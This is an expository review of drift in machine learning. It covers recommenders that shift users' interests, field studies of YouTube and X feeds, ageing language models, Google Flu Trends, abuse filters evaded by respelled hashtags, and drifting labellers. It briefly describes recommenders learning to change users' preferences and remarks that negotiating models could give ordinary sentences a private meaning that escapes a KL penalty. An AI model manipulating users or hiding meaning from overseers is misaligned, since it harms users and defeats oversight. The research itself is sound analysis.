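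Q-learning, another common algorithm, went wrong without any such selection: in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action. An agent that seldom changes its behaviour mostly cooperates after having cooperated, which earns 0, and mostly defects after having defected, which earns −0.5. Its estimate for cooperation is therefore at least as high as its estimate for defection, even though defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately.

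Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing an article on a topic raised a user's interest in that topic, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. The recommender was trained only to predict clicks. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the user base changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, this training caused more drift than ordinary training, but only above 60 per cent accuracy, apparently because weaker learners couldn't exploit the incentive.

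One possible fix is to move the learners between copies of the environment, so that none of them benefits from the users it has changed. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation. The simulation had drift built in, so it can't show how large the effect would be on a real site. But companies often choose between models by their results over several weeks, and this selection could favour a model that changes its users even if each model was trained only to predict the next click.

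### What studies of real platforms have found

A direct test would randomly assign users to a myopic or a long-horizon recommender for several months, then show both groups the same items and compare their choices. The available field studies instead record what a platform recommends, or change people's recommendations and then survey them about politics.

A 2024 study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that relying only on YouTube's recommendations led to less partisan viewing on average. The main worry has been that recommendations lead viewers to ever more extreme videos, and the study tested this with bots that either followed or disregarded them. It used the watch histories of nearly 88,000 real users from October 2021 to December 2022, according to The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing viewers, new study concludes*. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm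 Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes co-author Manoel Ribeiro as saying that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they typically do on YouTube.

This is good evidence that recommendations alone did not push the average viewer towards the extremes in those years, but it can't show where viewers' preferences came from. The people whose watch histories were used may have been on YouTube for years, so earlier recommendations could have shaped some of the taste that the comparison attributes to them. Because bots have no opinions, the experiment also can't measure whether recommendations change what viewers believe.

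Other audits give a more mixed picture. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) review several in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. One, with 100,000 automated accounts, concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme content, although the videos became only slightly more extreme along the way. Chen and colleagues (2023) took into account which channels people subscribed to. They found that few people watched extreme channels and that those who did were usually subscribers already, although a recommendation could have first led them there.

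An effect that is small on average can still affect many people. Paul, in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, reports researchers' warning that even slight amplification can do damage across YouTube's whole audience, about 247 million people in the United States alone. If it affected one in a thousand of them, that would be 247,000 people.

Liu, Hu and colleagues measured opinions directly, in four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that looked like YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from recommendations taken from YouTube. Each time, either two or three of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched, depending on the participant's group. The extra slant raised the liberal share of the videos liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it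 by 12 points among conservatives. Choosing at random would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so the change in what was recommended can explain the results by itself. A recommender trained on these clicks would register a stronger taste for one-sided videos even if nobody's taste had changed.

Most effects on opinions were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably, so a big immediate effect on these two issues is unlikely. In the fourth experiment, making some participants watch increasingly extreme videos also had no substantial effect. But the average session lasted only 23 minutes, and Liu, Hu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of months of viewing, effects on small vulnerable groups, or stronger effects of YouTube's algorithm before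 its 2019 changes.

The effects appear somewhat larger on X, formerly Twitter. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) compared posts picked by the platform's engagement-based ranking with the newest posts from accounts users followed. The ranked posts were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations, and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents. These were reactions to particular posts and may not last.

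In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting effects by randomly assigning 4,965 active users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6 to 25.2 per cent. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such deeper identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift.

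Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues explain that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after the switch, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. The same mechanism might explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no effect on political attitudes when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. That study could rule out attitudes quickly changing back once the algorithm was gone, but not that the algorithm had already influenced them.

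The estimate for switching the algorithm on comes from only about 1,200 people. They had chosen the chronological feed although the algorithmic one was the default, so they may respond differently from most users. About 15 per cent of all participants said they had not stuck to their assigned feed most of the time, which probably makes the measured effects too small. The study also covers only one platform in one summer, and it can't separate the effect of personalization from the effect of favouring conservative posts for everyone.

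The asymmetry also conflicts with the basic theory of performative prediction, which assumes that the data depend only on the current model. Someone who has left the algorithmic feed and someone who never used it now have the same kind of feed, but they follow different accounts and will click on different things. The data therefore depend on earlier models too, and going back to an old model doesn't bring back the old data. A platform that wants to measure its own influence would learn more from new users who have never had the algorithm than from switching it off for existing ones.

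## How does language move away from the models trained on it?

A recommender can cause much of the drift that affects it, whereas drift in language is mostly external. The exception is the growing amount of machine-written text online. People would still coin words, change governments and start discussing new subjects even if no one trained models on their writing. A language model's training data end on some date, and *temporal misalignment* is the gap between the period those data cover and the period of the text the model later works on.

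### What changes

A language model predicts the next word, y, from the preceding text, x. At least four things can change.

- New words and names appear. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, collected a large set of English news. In each month of 2018 and 2019, about 27 per cent of the distinct words had never occurred in the older articles they used for training. "Brexiteers" and "MeToo" are examples.
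- Old words get new uses. Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, trained a new model on Twitter posts every three months and had each one complete "I keep forgetting to bring a". The model from early 2020 ranked "bag" first. A quarter later the top choice was "mask".
- Facts change. After an election, the same question about who leads a country has a different answer. This is concept drift, because x is the same and the correct y is not.
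- The mix of topics changes, and some subjects move faster than others. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, compared the 10,000 most common words of different years. The vocabulary of restaurant reviews on Yelp hardly moved, while most other kinds of text shifted considerably.

The standard measure of how well a model predicts text is *perplexity*. For a text of N words w₁, w₂, …, w_N it is

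perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(w_i | w₁ … w_{i−1}))

Suppose a model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. If the third word is instead a name that was rare in its training data, with a probability of 1/2048 rather than 1/8, the perplexity rises from 4 to 16.

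### What an outdated model loses

Lazaridou and colleagues trained two models of 287 million parameters on each of three text collections. One learned from text up to September 2017. The control learned from the same amount of text, but some of it came from 2018 and 2019. The researchers then tested how well both models predicted the same 24,000 documents from those two years, which were in neither model's training data.

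| Text | Perplexity of the control | Perplexity of the older model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public news collection | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| Larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

About 35 per cent of the control's training documents for the larger news collection came from the test period, compared with 6 per cent for the public one. This gave the control a much bigger advantage on the larger collection, so the 16 per cent doesn't mean that collection changed more than twice as fast. More importantly, the gap between the two models grew from month to month in all three collections.

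The older model's predictions worsened most on names and numbers. Lazaridou and colleagues picked out 287 words, such as "Novichok", that were common in the test articles but either absent from the training data or at least five times rarer there. The older model's perplexity was 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words. Perplexity was 695 the first time one of these words appeared in an article. It fell to 76 when the word appeared again while the first mention was still within the text the model could use, because the model could copy the word.

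A model 60 per cent larger predicted better overall but lost ground just as quickly. By the end of 2019, the smaller control had overtaken it.

Loureiro and colleagues found similar losses on Twitter. Their models fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it, so the team used pseudo-perplexity, which hides each word in turn and scores the model's prediction from the words on both sides. The model trained on data up to March 2020 scored 4.52 on tweets from its last training quarter and 5.14 on tweets from the end of 2021, which is 13.68 per cent worse. The later tweets probably weren't harder in themselves, since the model updated to the end of 2021 scored almost the same on both sets, 4.47 and 4.46.

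Newer models in the series were also trained on more tweets. To separate recency from quantity, Loureiro and colleagues took the model for the third quarter of 2021 and doubled its training tweets from that quarter. This lowered its pseudo-perplexity on fourth-quarter tweets from 4.565 to 4.534. Adding the same number of fourth-quarter tweets instead lowered it to 4.463. In this one comparison, recency therefore accounts for about 70 per cent of the improvement from adding fourth-quarter tweets.

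Perplexity is a poor guide to how drift affects a particular application. Luu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 (trained it further) for each of eight tasks, using labelled examples from different periods. They then estimated how many points a model loses for each period between its labelled examples and the test data. They usually scored models by F1, which combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are right, on a scale up to 100. The loss was 7.7 points for telling Democratic from Republican politicians by their tweets and 5.5 for identifying a news article's publisher. It was only about 1 point for sorting names in tweets into people, places and organizations, and 0.3 for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review. The periods differ in length, so the comparison is rough, but performance clearly fell at very different rates on the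 two Twitter tasks.

A model fine-tuned on 2015 tweets scored 91.4 on tweets from 2015 and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, about what coin tosses would score. Part of the drop may come from a change in the mix of labels, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in the 2015 data and the ratio had reversed by 2020.

### Does the model get worse, or is newer data better?

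The score fell 43 points, from 91.4 to 48.4. However, a model fine-tuned on 2020 tweets scored only 78.0 on tweets from 2020, so about 13 of those points would be missing even with fresh labels. Researchers disagree about which comparison to make, so the loss attributed to old labels can be either 43 points or about 30.

Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, separate two quantities. Let s(i, j) be the score of a model trained on period i and tested on period j. Then

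deterioration: s(i, j+1) − s(i, j)

adaptation: s(i+1, j) − s(i, j)

Deterioration follows one model through successive tests, and a negative value means it got worse. Adaptation holds the test fixed and compares a newer model with an older one. Most earlier studies had tested all their models on a single late period. According to Agarwal and Nenkova, that design can show that newer training data help, but it can't show that an existing model deteriorates. They measured both quantities on four tasks. These are the results for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, after fine-tuning:

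| Task and years | Oldest labels, first test | Oldest labels, last test | Newest labels, last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets, 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews, 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Restoring capital letters, 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Section of a newspaper article, 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

New labels helped on every task. But the old model's scores rose over time on the first two tasks, and only the newspaper section task showed a statistically significant decline. Pretraining seems to protect a model from this decline. When Agarwal and Nenkova repeated the newspaper task with a network that had not been pretrained, its score fell from 59.7 to 48.0.

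An old model can score higher on later tests simply because those tests are easier. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, which made tweets longer and put more names in them. Every RoBERTa model in the study scored 9 or 10 points higher on 2019 tweets than on 2018 tweets because the 2019 tweets were easier. Comparing one model's scores across years mixes the effect of its age with the difficulty of each test, so Luu and colleagues held the test fixed.

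A company needs the deterioration score to know whether its users now see more errors, and the adaptation score to decide whether to pay for new labels. Neither score isolates the effect of a model's ageing, but the month-by-month comparison in *Mind the Gap* comes close. A month of harder text raises the perplexity of both the old model and the control. As long as difficulty affects both models in proportion, it can't explain a gap between them that keeps growing.

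The studies also used different tasks. Agarwal and Nenkova used only tasks in which the right answer doesn't depend on the date. For example, a positive review from 2001 is still positive. The right answer in next-word prediction often does depend on the date, so their result is compatible with a steady rise in perplexity.

In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) applied the fixed-test design to ten models and five Twitter tasks. They trained each model either on older tweets or on an equally large set that included tweets from the test period. Training on older tweets lowered scores by 4.5 points in hate speech detection, 2.4 in finding names, 1.7 in deciding which meaning of a name applies and 0.8 in topic classification, but did not lower them in sentiment classification. Ushio and Camacho-Collados suggest that the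 drop is larger for tasks that depend on names and events.

The hate speech figure is less general than it looks. The test tweets cover only about ten days in March 2015, and the examples the models most consistently got right after training on newer tweets are about contestants on the television programme *My Kitchen Rules*. The older tweets also included a smaller share of hateful tweets, and when Ushio and Camacho-Collados equalized that share, the relative gain from newer data fell from 5.2 to 3.1 per cent.

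### New text and new labels

New labels are expensive and new text is nearly free, so one remedy is to continue pretraining on recent text and keep the old labels. For some of the models that Ushio and Camacho-Collados tested, the pretraining data included tweets from the test period. If that made up for outdated labels, these models should have gained less from new labels than the others did. They gained less in finding names (3.5 per cent against 3.8), but more in deciding between meanings (2.1 against 1.9) and in topic classification (2.0 against 0.6). The models also differ in size and amount of pretraining text, so the comparison isn't clean.

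Luu and colleagues ran a better-controlled version and got the same result. Extra pretraining on tweets from 2020 raised the 2015 party classifier's score on 2020 tweets from 48.4 to 50.8, while new labels raised it to 78.0. A model trained on labels from before 2000 to classify terms in computer science abstracts scored 57.2 on papers from 2010 to 2016. Extra pretraining on old scientific papers raised this to 66.4, and on recent ones to 66.8, so nearly all of the benefit came from pretraining on scientific text of any date.

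A likely explanation is that unlabelled text shows how P(x) has changed but not P(y|x). A model can train on every tweet from 2020 without learning which party now uses which phrases. Agarwal and Nenkova got better results with self-labelling, in which the old model labels the new text and a new model learns from both the old human labels and the new automatic ones. This helped consistently, although on newspaper sections RoBERTa gained only 1.0 point, compared with 5.8 from new human labels.

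### Updating without starting again

When the task is to predict the next word, ordinary text contains its own labels, and continued training works much better. Lazaridou and colleagues used *dynamic evaluation*, in which the model takes a few training steps on each batch of documents as it arrives. Perplexity on the 287 new words fell from 110 to 66, but on all words in the same collection it fell only from 22.45 to 22.17. Updating the 198,000 bias terms, less than a thousandth of the parameters, worked nearly as well as updating everything. The updated models got worse at predicting older text, and on both news collections they still became outdated, though more slowly.

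Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested continued training on a much larger scale at Apple. They used 114 snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024 and revealed them to the model one at a time. As a baseline, they trained a new model from scratch roughly every two years, seven models in all, on a total of 1.16 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared this with a single 3-billion-parameter model that kept learning every month, on 440 billion tokens. Half of each month's training text was new and half was replayed from earlier months. They also lowered the maximum learning rate from month to month.

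The single model did about as well as the retrained series on old months and better on current ones, using 2.6 times less computation. On current text, its perplexity was 1.6 per cent above that of a model trained on all 114 months at once, compared with 3.8 per cent for the series. For both approaches, the gap grew to around 17 per cent on months after their training data ended.

How much old text to mix in depends on the subject. The next table gives the excess perplexity of three mixtures on current text, again relative to a model trained on all months. None of the three uses the monthly reduction in learning rate.

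| Training text each month | General web | Programming questions (Stack Overflow) | PyTorch manual | Mathematics questions | NumPy manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | −1.1% | 4.6% | −0.2% | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| Half new, half old | 0.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% | −0.8% | 3.9% |
| Equal share from every month so far | 4.5% | 9.1% | 12.6% | −2.5% | 3.9% |

PyTorch, a programming library, came out in 2016, so web text from before then contains nothing about it, and replaying that text wastes training. Mathematics changes slowly, and the earlier snapshots were the most useful for it, much as old film ratings were still useful in Koren's recommender. No method beat retraining on every test, and a company that wants one general model has to compromise. Li and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions, so the best mixture for a large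 commercial model may differ.

Another approach is to put a date in front of each training text. Dhingra and colleagues did this in 2022, and Loureiro and colleagues planned to do the same. The model can then learn one continuation of "The president of Brazil is" for 2018 and another for 2019, without the two contradicting each other. This doesn't prepare the model for years after its training data ends, because no training text carries those dates.

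It is also possible to do arithmetic on the weights themselves, an approach associated with Nylund and colleagues (2024). Fine-tune copies of one model with weights θ₀ on text from different years and subtract θ₀ from each result. The differences, τ, are *time vectors*. A model for a year in between is then

θ = θ₀ + (1 − a) τ₂₀₁₅ + a τ₂₀₁₇

Setting a = 0.5 estimates a 2016 model without using any text from 2016. Setting a above 1 extrapolates into the future, which assumes that language keeps moving in the same direction. That assumption may be reasonable for gradual changes in style, but combining old vectors can't supply new information, such as the name of a minister who was unknown in 2017.

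### Knowledge after the cutoff

The early measurements come from models that are tiny by present standards, but current models still have cutoff dates. *Re-Search* (2026) lists six models with cutoffs between June 2024 and August 2025, so someone using them in 2026 may get answers from a model one or two years out of date. The dates are also uncertain. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the developer's documentation points to about May 2025, while an outside test of the model's behaviour points to July.

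*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates a model's training cutoff by asking 1,713 questions about news events that nobody could have answered reliably in advance, and looking for the date after which accuracy drops. *TiEBe* (2025), which also asks about notable events, found roughly stable accuracy for 2015 to 2022 and a marked drop for 2023 to 2025, in line with the cutoffs of the models it tested.

The drop is sometimes gradual. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), the accuracy of models including GPT-5 on questions about current medical guidelines declined almost linearly with the year of the guideline, with no sudden fall at the cutoff. One possible reason is that people keep writing about an event or a guideline for years, so the training data contains little about a recent one even if it falls before the cutoff. *TiC-LM* supports this explanation, since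 its models often predicted a given month's Wikipedia best after training on web snapshots from years later. If this explanation is right, a model's knowledge starts to thin out well before its official cutoff.

Most of these tests follow fixed models through changing questions, so they share the weakness of the deterioration score. *NeoQA* (2025) found a steady decline on weekly news quizzes from 2022 to 2024 but warned that differences between the quizzes could explain part of it. *Test of Time* (2025) found that eight leading models showed no decline after their cutoffs on questions that a language model had generated from scientific papers over 26 months. Other questions did show a decline, but it disappeared when a language model rephrased them, although the underlying solutions stayed the same. A model may have seen the exact wording of older test questions during training, so some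 apparent ageing may be the loss of that unfair advantage on newer questions.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell whether the newest models do worse on recent text because it postdates their training data. All nine models it tested solved a smaller share of the puzzles posted after a cutoff date than of those posted in 2020 or earlier. The drop ranged from 6 percentage points for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to 24 for xAI's Grok 4.7. But there were only 56 recent puzzles, and only the three largest drops were more than twice their standard error. Two of those three were for Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5, whose training data run to June 2026 and so cover the period when the recent puzzles were posted. A lack of recent training data can't explain those two drops, so the newer puzzles may be harder.

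Current models clearly lack information about events after their training cutoff, but there is little evidence so far that they reason less well about newer material once they have the facts.

### How far search closes the gap

With a search tool, a model can read a fact it never learned. Lazaridou and colleagues already had evidence that this should work. When their models had to name government officials of 2019 from memory, those whose training data ended earlier were less accurate. But when models were given the relevant news article from 2009, those with training data ending in 2008 did as well as those with data ending in 2009.

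Without search, current models do poorly on recent facts. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests models on facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff among them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without search, which roughly indicates how many answers a model can infer or guess.

Commercial chatbots do far better on fresh news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six of them answered 150 new questions a day for two weeks, and 88.1 per cent of the answers were correct. The best reached about 95 per cent, while GPT-5 got roughly one question in seven wrong. On an earlier test of this kind, the best systems with retrieval scored about 60 per cent in 2022 and a little over 80 in 2024. The studies behind the 23 and 88 per cent figures used different questions and models, so the difference can't be attributed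 to search alone. It does suggest that search closes most of the gap for news facts, in conditions that the chatbot study describes as favourable.

Tests designed for search agents can exaggerate how much search contributes. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models on four such benchmarks with all tools turned off, giving each model four attempts per question. On average, at least one attempt was correct for 38.9 per cent of the questions. Turning search on added 49.4 points to one model's score and 28.5 points to the score of another model that had done better without search.

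The remaining errors can arise when the model has to recognize that its knowledge may be out of date, find a relevant page, open it, or follow it where it contradicts what the model learned in training. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) focuses on the first step and scores whether a model searches, answers or abstains. *Retrieved but Not Read* gives every model the same ten search results, which separates finding a page from using it, and records how often a model opens none of them. Outsiders can't always separate the two. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) could reach the built-in search of Google's Gemini models only through other models, because that search doesn't reveal the results it returns.

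### When reward changes the language

"Language drift" also has a second meaning, in which the model's own messages stop being ordinary language. Suppose two language models negotiate over books and hats, and each gets a reward that depends only on the deal. Nothing in that reward requires English. If repeating "to me" three times happens to secure three hats, training reinforces it as readily as a proper sentence, and after enough updates people can no longer read the messages. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model, taken before this training began:

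r′ = r − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability of message y under the model in training, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the frozen copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the model's messages, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. With β = 0.1, a message that has become 1,000 times as likely as before incurs a penalty of about 0.7, so the model will still use it if it improves the deal by one point. A larger β would prevent that but make it harder to learn useful new behaviour. The penalty only keeps messages probable under the frozen copy, so two models could still give ordinary sentences a private meaning with little penalty. The frozen copy also has a cutoff date, so the penalty discourages words that entered the language after that date.

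## How do online crowds change, and what happens to models that rely on them?

An online crowd is a large number of people whose searches, posts, purchases or labels serve as data for machine learning. This data can drift because language changes. It can also drift because people join or leave the crowd, react to changes on the platform, or try to evade the model.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends (GFT) used Google searches to estimate the percentage of doctor visits in the United States that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish that figure, usually about two weeks late, and search data could provide an estimate sooner.

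Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 past data points on flu. With so many candidates, some will match by chance. If each useless term had a one-in-a-million chance of fitting well, about 50 would get through. Others match only because they peak in winter, such as searches about high school basketball, and the engineers removed these by hand. The first version of the model still detected winter as well as flu, and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which spread outside the usual season. Google updated the model that year and then made few changes until October 2013.

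In February 2013, the journal *Nature* reported that GFT was predicting more than twice the CDC's figure. GFT had already overestimated flu in the 2011–12 season by more than 50 per cent, and it was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011. Alarming news stories can't account for two years of overestimates, although the usual explanation was that they made healthy people search for flu. GFT had also coped with earlier scares.

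Changes to the search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone with a cough might then look up the difference between a cold and the flu. Searches like that, and for flu treatments, closely tracked GFT's errors. The evidence is circumstantial, however. Google never published the 45 terms in the model, so outsiders had to guess them with another Google tool. The company also reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone.

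If this explanation is right, GFT suffered from concept drift. The same number of searches now indicated less flu, because people were searching more without being any sicker. The model relied on search habits staying the same, but Google changed them by improving its search engine for business reasons, without anyone trying to mislead GFT.

A much simpler forecast did better. It used only older CDC figures and the time of year, and the CDC figures could be three weeks old and still beat GFT. Combining them with GFT's estimates and its recent errors did better still:

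| Forecast | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| GFT alone | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures and season | 0.311 |
| Both, corrected for GFT's recent errors | 0.232 |

The correction works because one week's error predicted the next week's. A simple version halves GFT's next estimate if its recent estimates were twice the official figure, and nobody needs to know why they were high. But the correction depends on a steady supply of official data, and it lags whenever the error changes suddenly. In *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) stress that GFT's problems are not inherent to big data. The table supports this point, since adding the search data cut the error of the CDC-based forecast by a quarter.

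### New members and old habits

In a smaller community, the language can change because its members change. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) describes a 2013 study by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues of two communities that review beer. Newcomers first adopted the community's current language, then stopped adapting at a point that depended on how long they would end up staying. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) compares this pattern to how children learn a dialect from parents and peers and then keep it as adults.

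Turnover alone can therefore make a model of the community outdated. Suppose 10 per cent of active members leave each month and newcomers replace them. After a year, only 28 per cent of the original members remain (0.9¹² = 0.28), so most posts come from people whose writing was not in the training data, even if no individual has changed style. The inputs have changed, but what counts as a favourable review or an insult may be the same as before.

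Low turnover doesn't guarantee stable language, though. *Community Identity and User Engagement in a Multi-Community Landscape* (Zhang, Hamilton and colleagues, 2017) compared almost 300 communities on Reddit, a large discussion site, and found that those with a distinctive and fast-changing identity were more likely to keep their users. These communities also had larger gaps between newcomers and existing users, so a model trained on existing users' language may do worst on newcomers.

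### Testing abuse filters on later months

Filters for abusive posts are a good test of how much such changes matter, because moderators keep producing fresh labels. In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) used 256,173 comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had rejected about 6.5 per cent of them. Justen and colleagues trained one classifier on comments from the first year and tested it on the following months. For comparison, they trained another on the same number of comments drawn from the whole period, with about a third from the test months. Neither was trained on the test comments themselves. The scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for data with equal numbers of accepted and rejected comments.

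| Test month | Trained on the first year | Trained on the whole period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

The older classifier lost 18 points between November and June, but the comparison classifier also lost 12, so some of the drop may have come from comments that were harder to classify rather than from outdated training data. But the comparison classifier was also trained mostly on old comments, so the 6-point difference probably understates the effect of outdated training data.

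The gap widened abruptly in March 2020, when people began commenting on the pandemic. The classifiers sorted comments using the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs. "Corona" occurred 3,019 times in March and April but never in the first year, so the older classifier had learned nothing about it. This was mainly a change in the inputs. Justen and colleagues point out that the concept can also change, for example if the newspaper's management decides to tolerate harsher comments.

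When Justen and colleagues trained a model on comments from one four-month block and tested it on others, F1 fell by up to 0.31 on later blocks but little or not at all on earlier ones. They suggest that news vocabulary accumulates, so recent comments still contain words from older stories. This effect seems to weaken over longer periods. *ParsHate* (2026) tested a model trained on Persian posts from 2020 to early 2023 on posts going back to 2013, and it did worse on the early years. The training posts came from a different dataset, so differences in labelling may have contributed.

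According to *HALTT* (2026), studies consistently find that models perform much worse on text from distant periods. In Florio, Basile and Patti's *Time of your hate* (2020), an Italian language model was highly sensitive to the age of its labelled tweets, but using tweets from a suitable time window improved its results even with fewer labels. Justen and colleagues report that the model's F1 fell by 0.227 within six months of test data, while a simpler classifier's fell by 0.284.

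### Do large language models have the same problem?

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models classified Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as hateful or not. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.762 for 2017 to 0.603 for 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on the older meanings of words. For example, "gammon" is a kind of ham, but the word became a political insult.

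GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so it wasn't short of text from the test years. A simpler explanation is that hateful posts became rarer in the test data. One of the small models never correctly identified a hateful post. If it called everything harmless, and a share s of the posts was harmless, its F1 on harmless posts would be

F1 = 2s / (1 + s)

Its scores were 0.671 for 2017 and 0.828 for 2022, which gives s = 0.50 and s = 0.71. Hateful posts would then have fallen from about half of all posts to 29 per cent. With fewer hateful posts, false alarms make up more of what a model flags, and F1 falls even if the model is as good as before.

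Given these shares of hateful posts, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81 per cent of hateful posts in both years, and wrongly flagged about 31 per cent of other posts in 2017 and 36 per cent in 2022. With its 2017 error rates and the 2022 mix of posts, its F1 would have been about 0.63. The change in the mix, known as label shift, therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths of the decline, and that part of the decline is weak evidence of whether GPT-4o understood newer insults.

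A second experiment avoids the problem because the mix stays the same. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on 341 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one version replaces a word with a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", without changing the meaning. Six of the models classified the two versions differently in more than 10 per cent of the pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4 per cent, and Perspective, a comment filter from Google's parent company Alphabet, in 2.9 per cent. New words can change even a large model's classifications, although those of some much smaller models changed less often.

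The models' ranking on the Reddit posts also showed no clear relation to their ranking on four standard hate-speech tests. All four correlations were slightly negative, but with 20 models the 90 per cent intervals all included zero. Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that fixed tests are unreliable guides to performance over time. The result at least gives a platform little reason to assume that the model that scores best on a fixed test will also do best on next year's posts.

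### Writing around the filter

Some writers try to hide content from moderators, unlike the people who wrote about lockdowns to the German newspaper. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* studies a community that promotes eating disorders, whose members responded to a content ban by respelling their hashtags, as in the title. The ban gave them an incentive to change a model's inputs, though the tags still meant the same to the people using them.

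Respelling a word gets it past a list of banned words or a classifier that treats each spelling as a separate word, because neither connects the new form with the old one. A model that splits words into pieces is more likely to catch the new form, because much of the spelling is unchanged, but writers can respond by changing the spelling further.

This is induced drift, so retraining may not end it. Once a platform can recognize a coded spelling, its users have a reason to invent another. But new spellings take effort to spread, because other members have to recognize them too, and they are less useful if the filter catches them quickly.

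Manipulation can also add misleading data instead of hiding posts. Campaigns and companies have used tactics to make a candidate or product trend on Twitter because they knew journalists were watching. A model that estimates popularity from counts of such activity can be misled in the same way, and manipulators have more reason to target it as more people rely on it.

### When the labellers change

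Human labels can drift even if the posts stay the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) notes that judgements of abusive language shift between labelling sessions and depend on the conditions under which people make them. It studies systems that pass some cases to a human expert, which helps only while the expert is more reliable than the model. In its hate-speech experiment, one simulated expert becomes steadily less accurate over ten tweets, and another follows a pattern of improving with practice and then tiring. The experiment uses simulated experts because the dataset of 24,783 tweets doesn't record each annotator's accuracy over time, so the results can't show how quickly real annotators drift.

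Labellers can also hand the work to a language model, and those paid per item have an incentive to do so. The labels then record the model's output instead of the labellers' judgement. For a classifier meant to learn what people find abusive, this is concept drift in the training data, although nobody's view of abuse has changed.

The usual check, comparing several people's answers, can make such labels look better than they are. Suppose three people each judge a post correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another. All three agree on 52 per cent of posts, and the majority is right on 90 per cent. If all three instead copy the same model, which is right 85 per cent of the time, they agree on every post and each person's accuracy improves, but the majority is right on only 85 per cent of posts because all three make the same mistakes.

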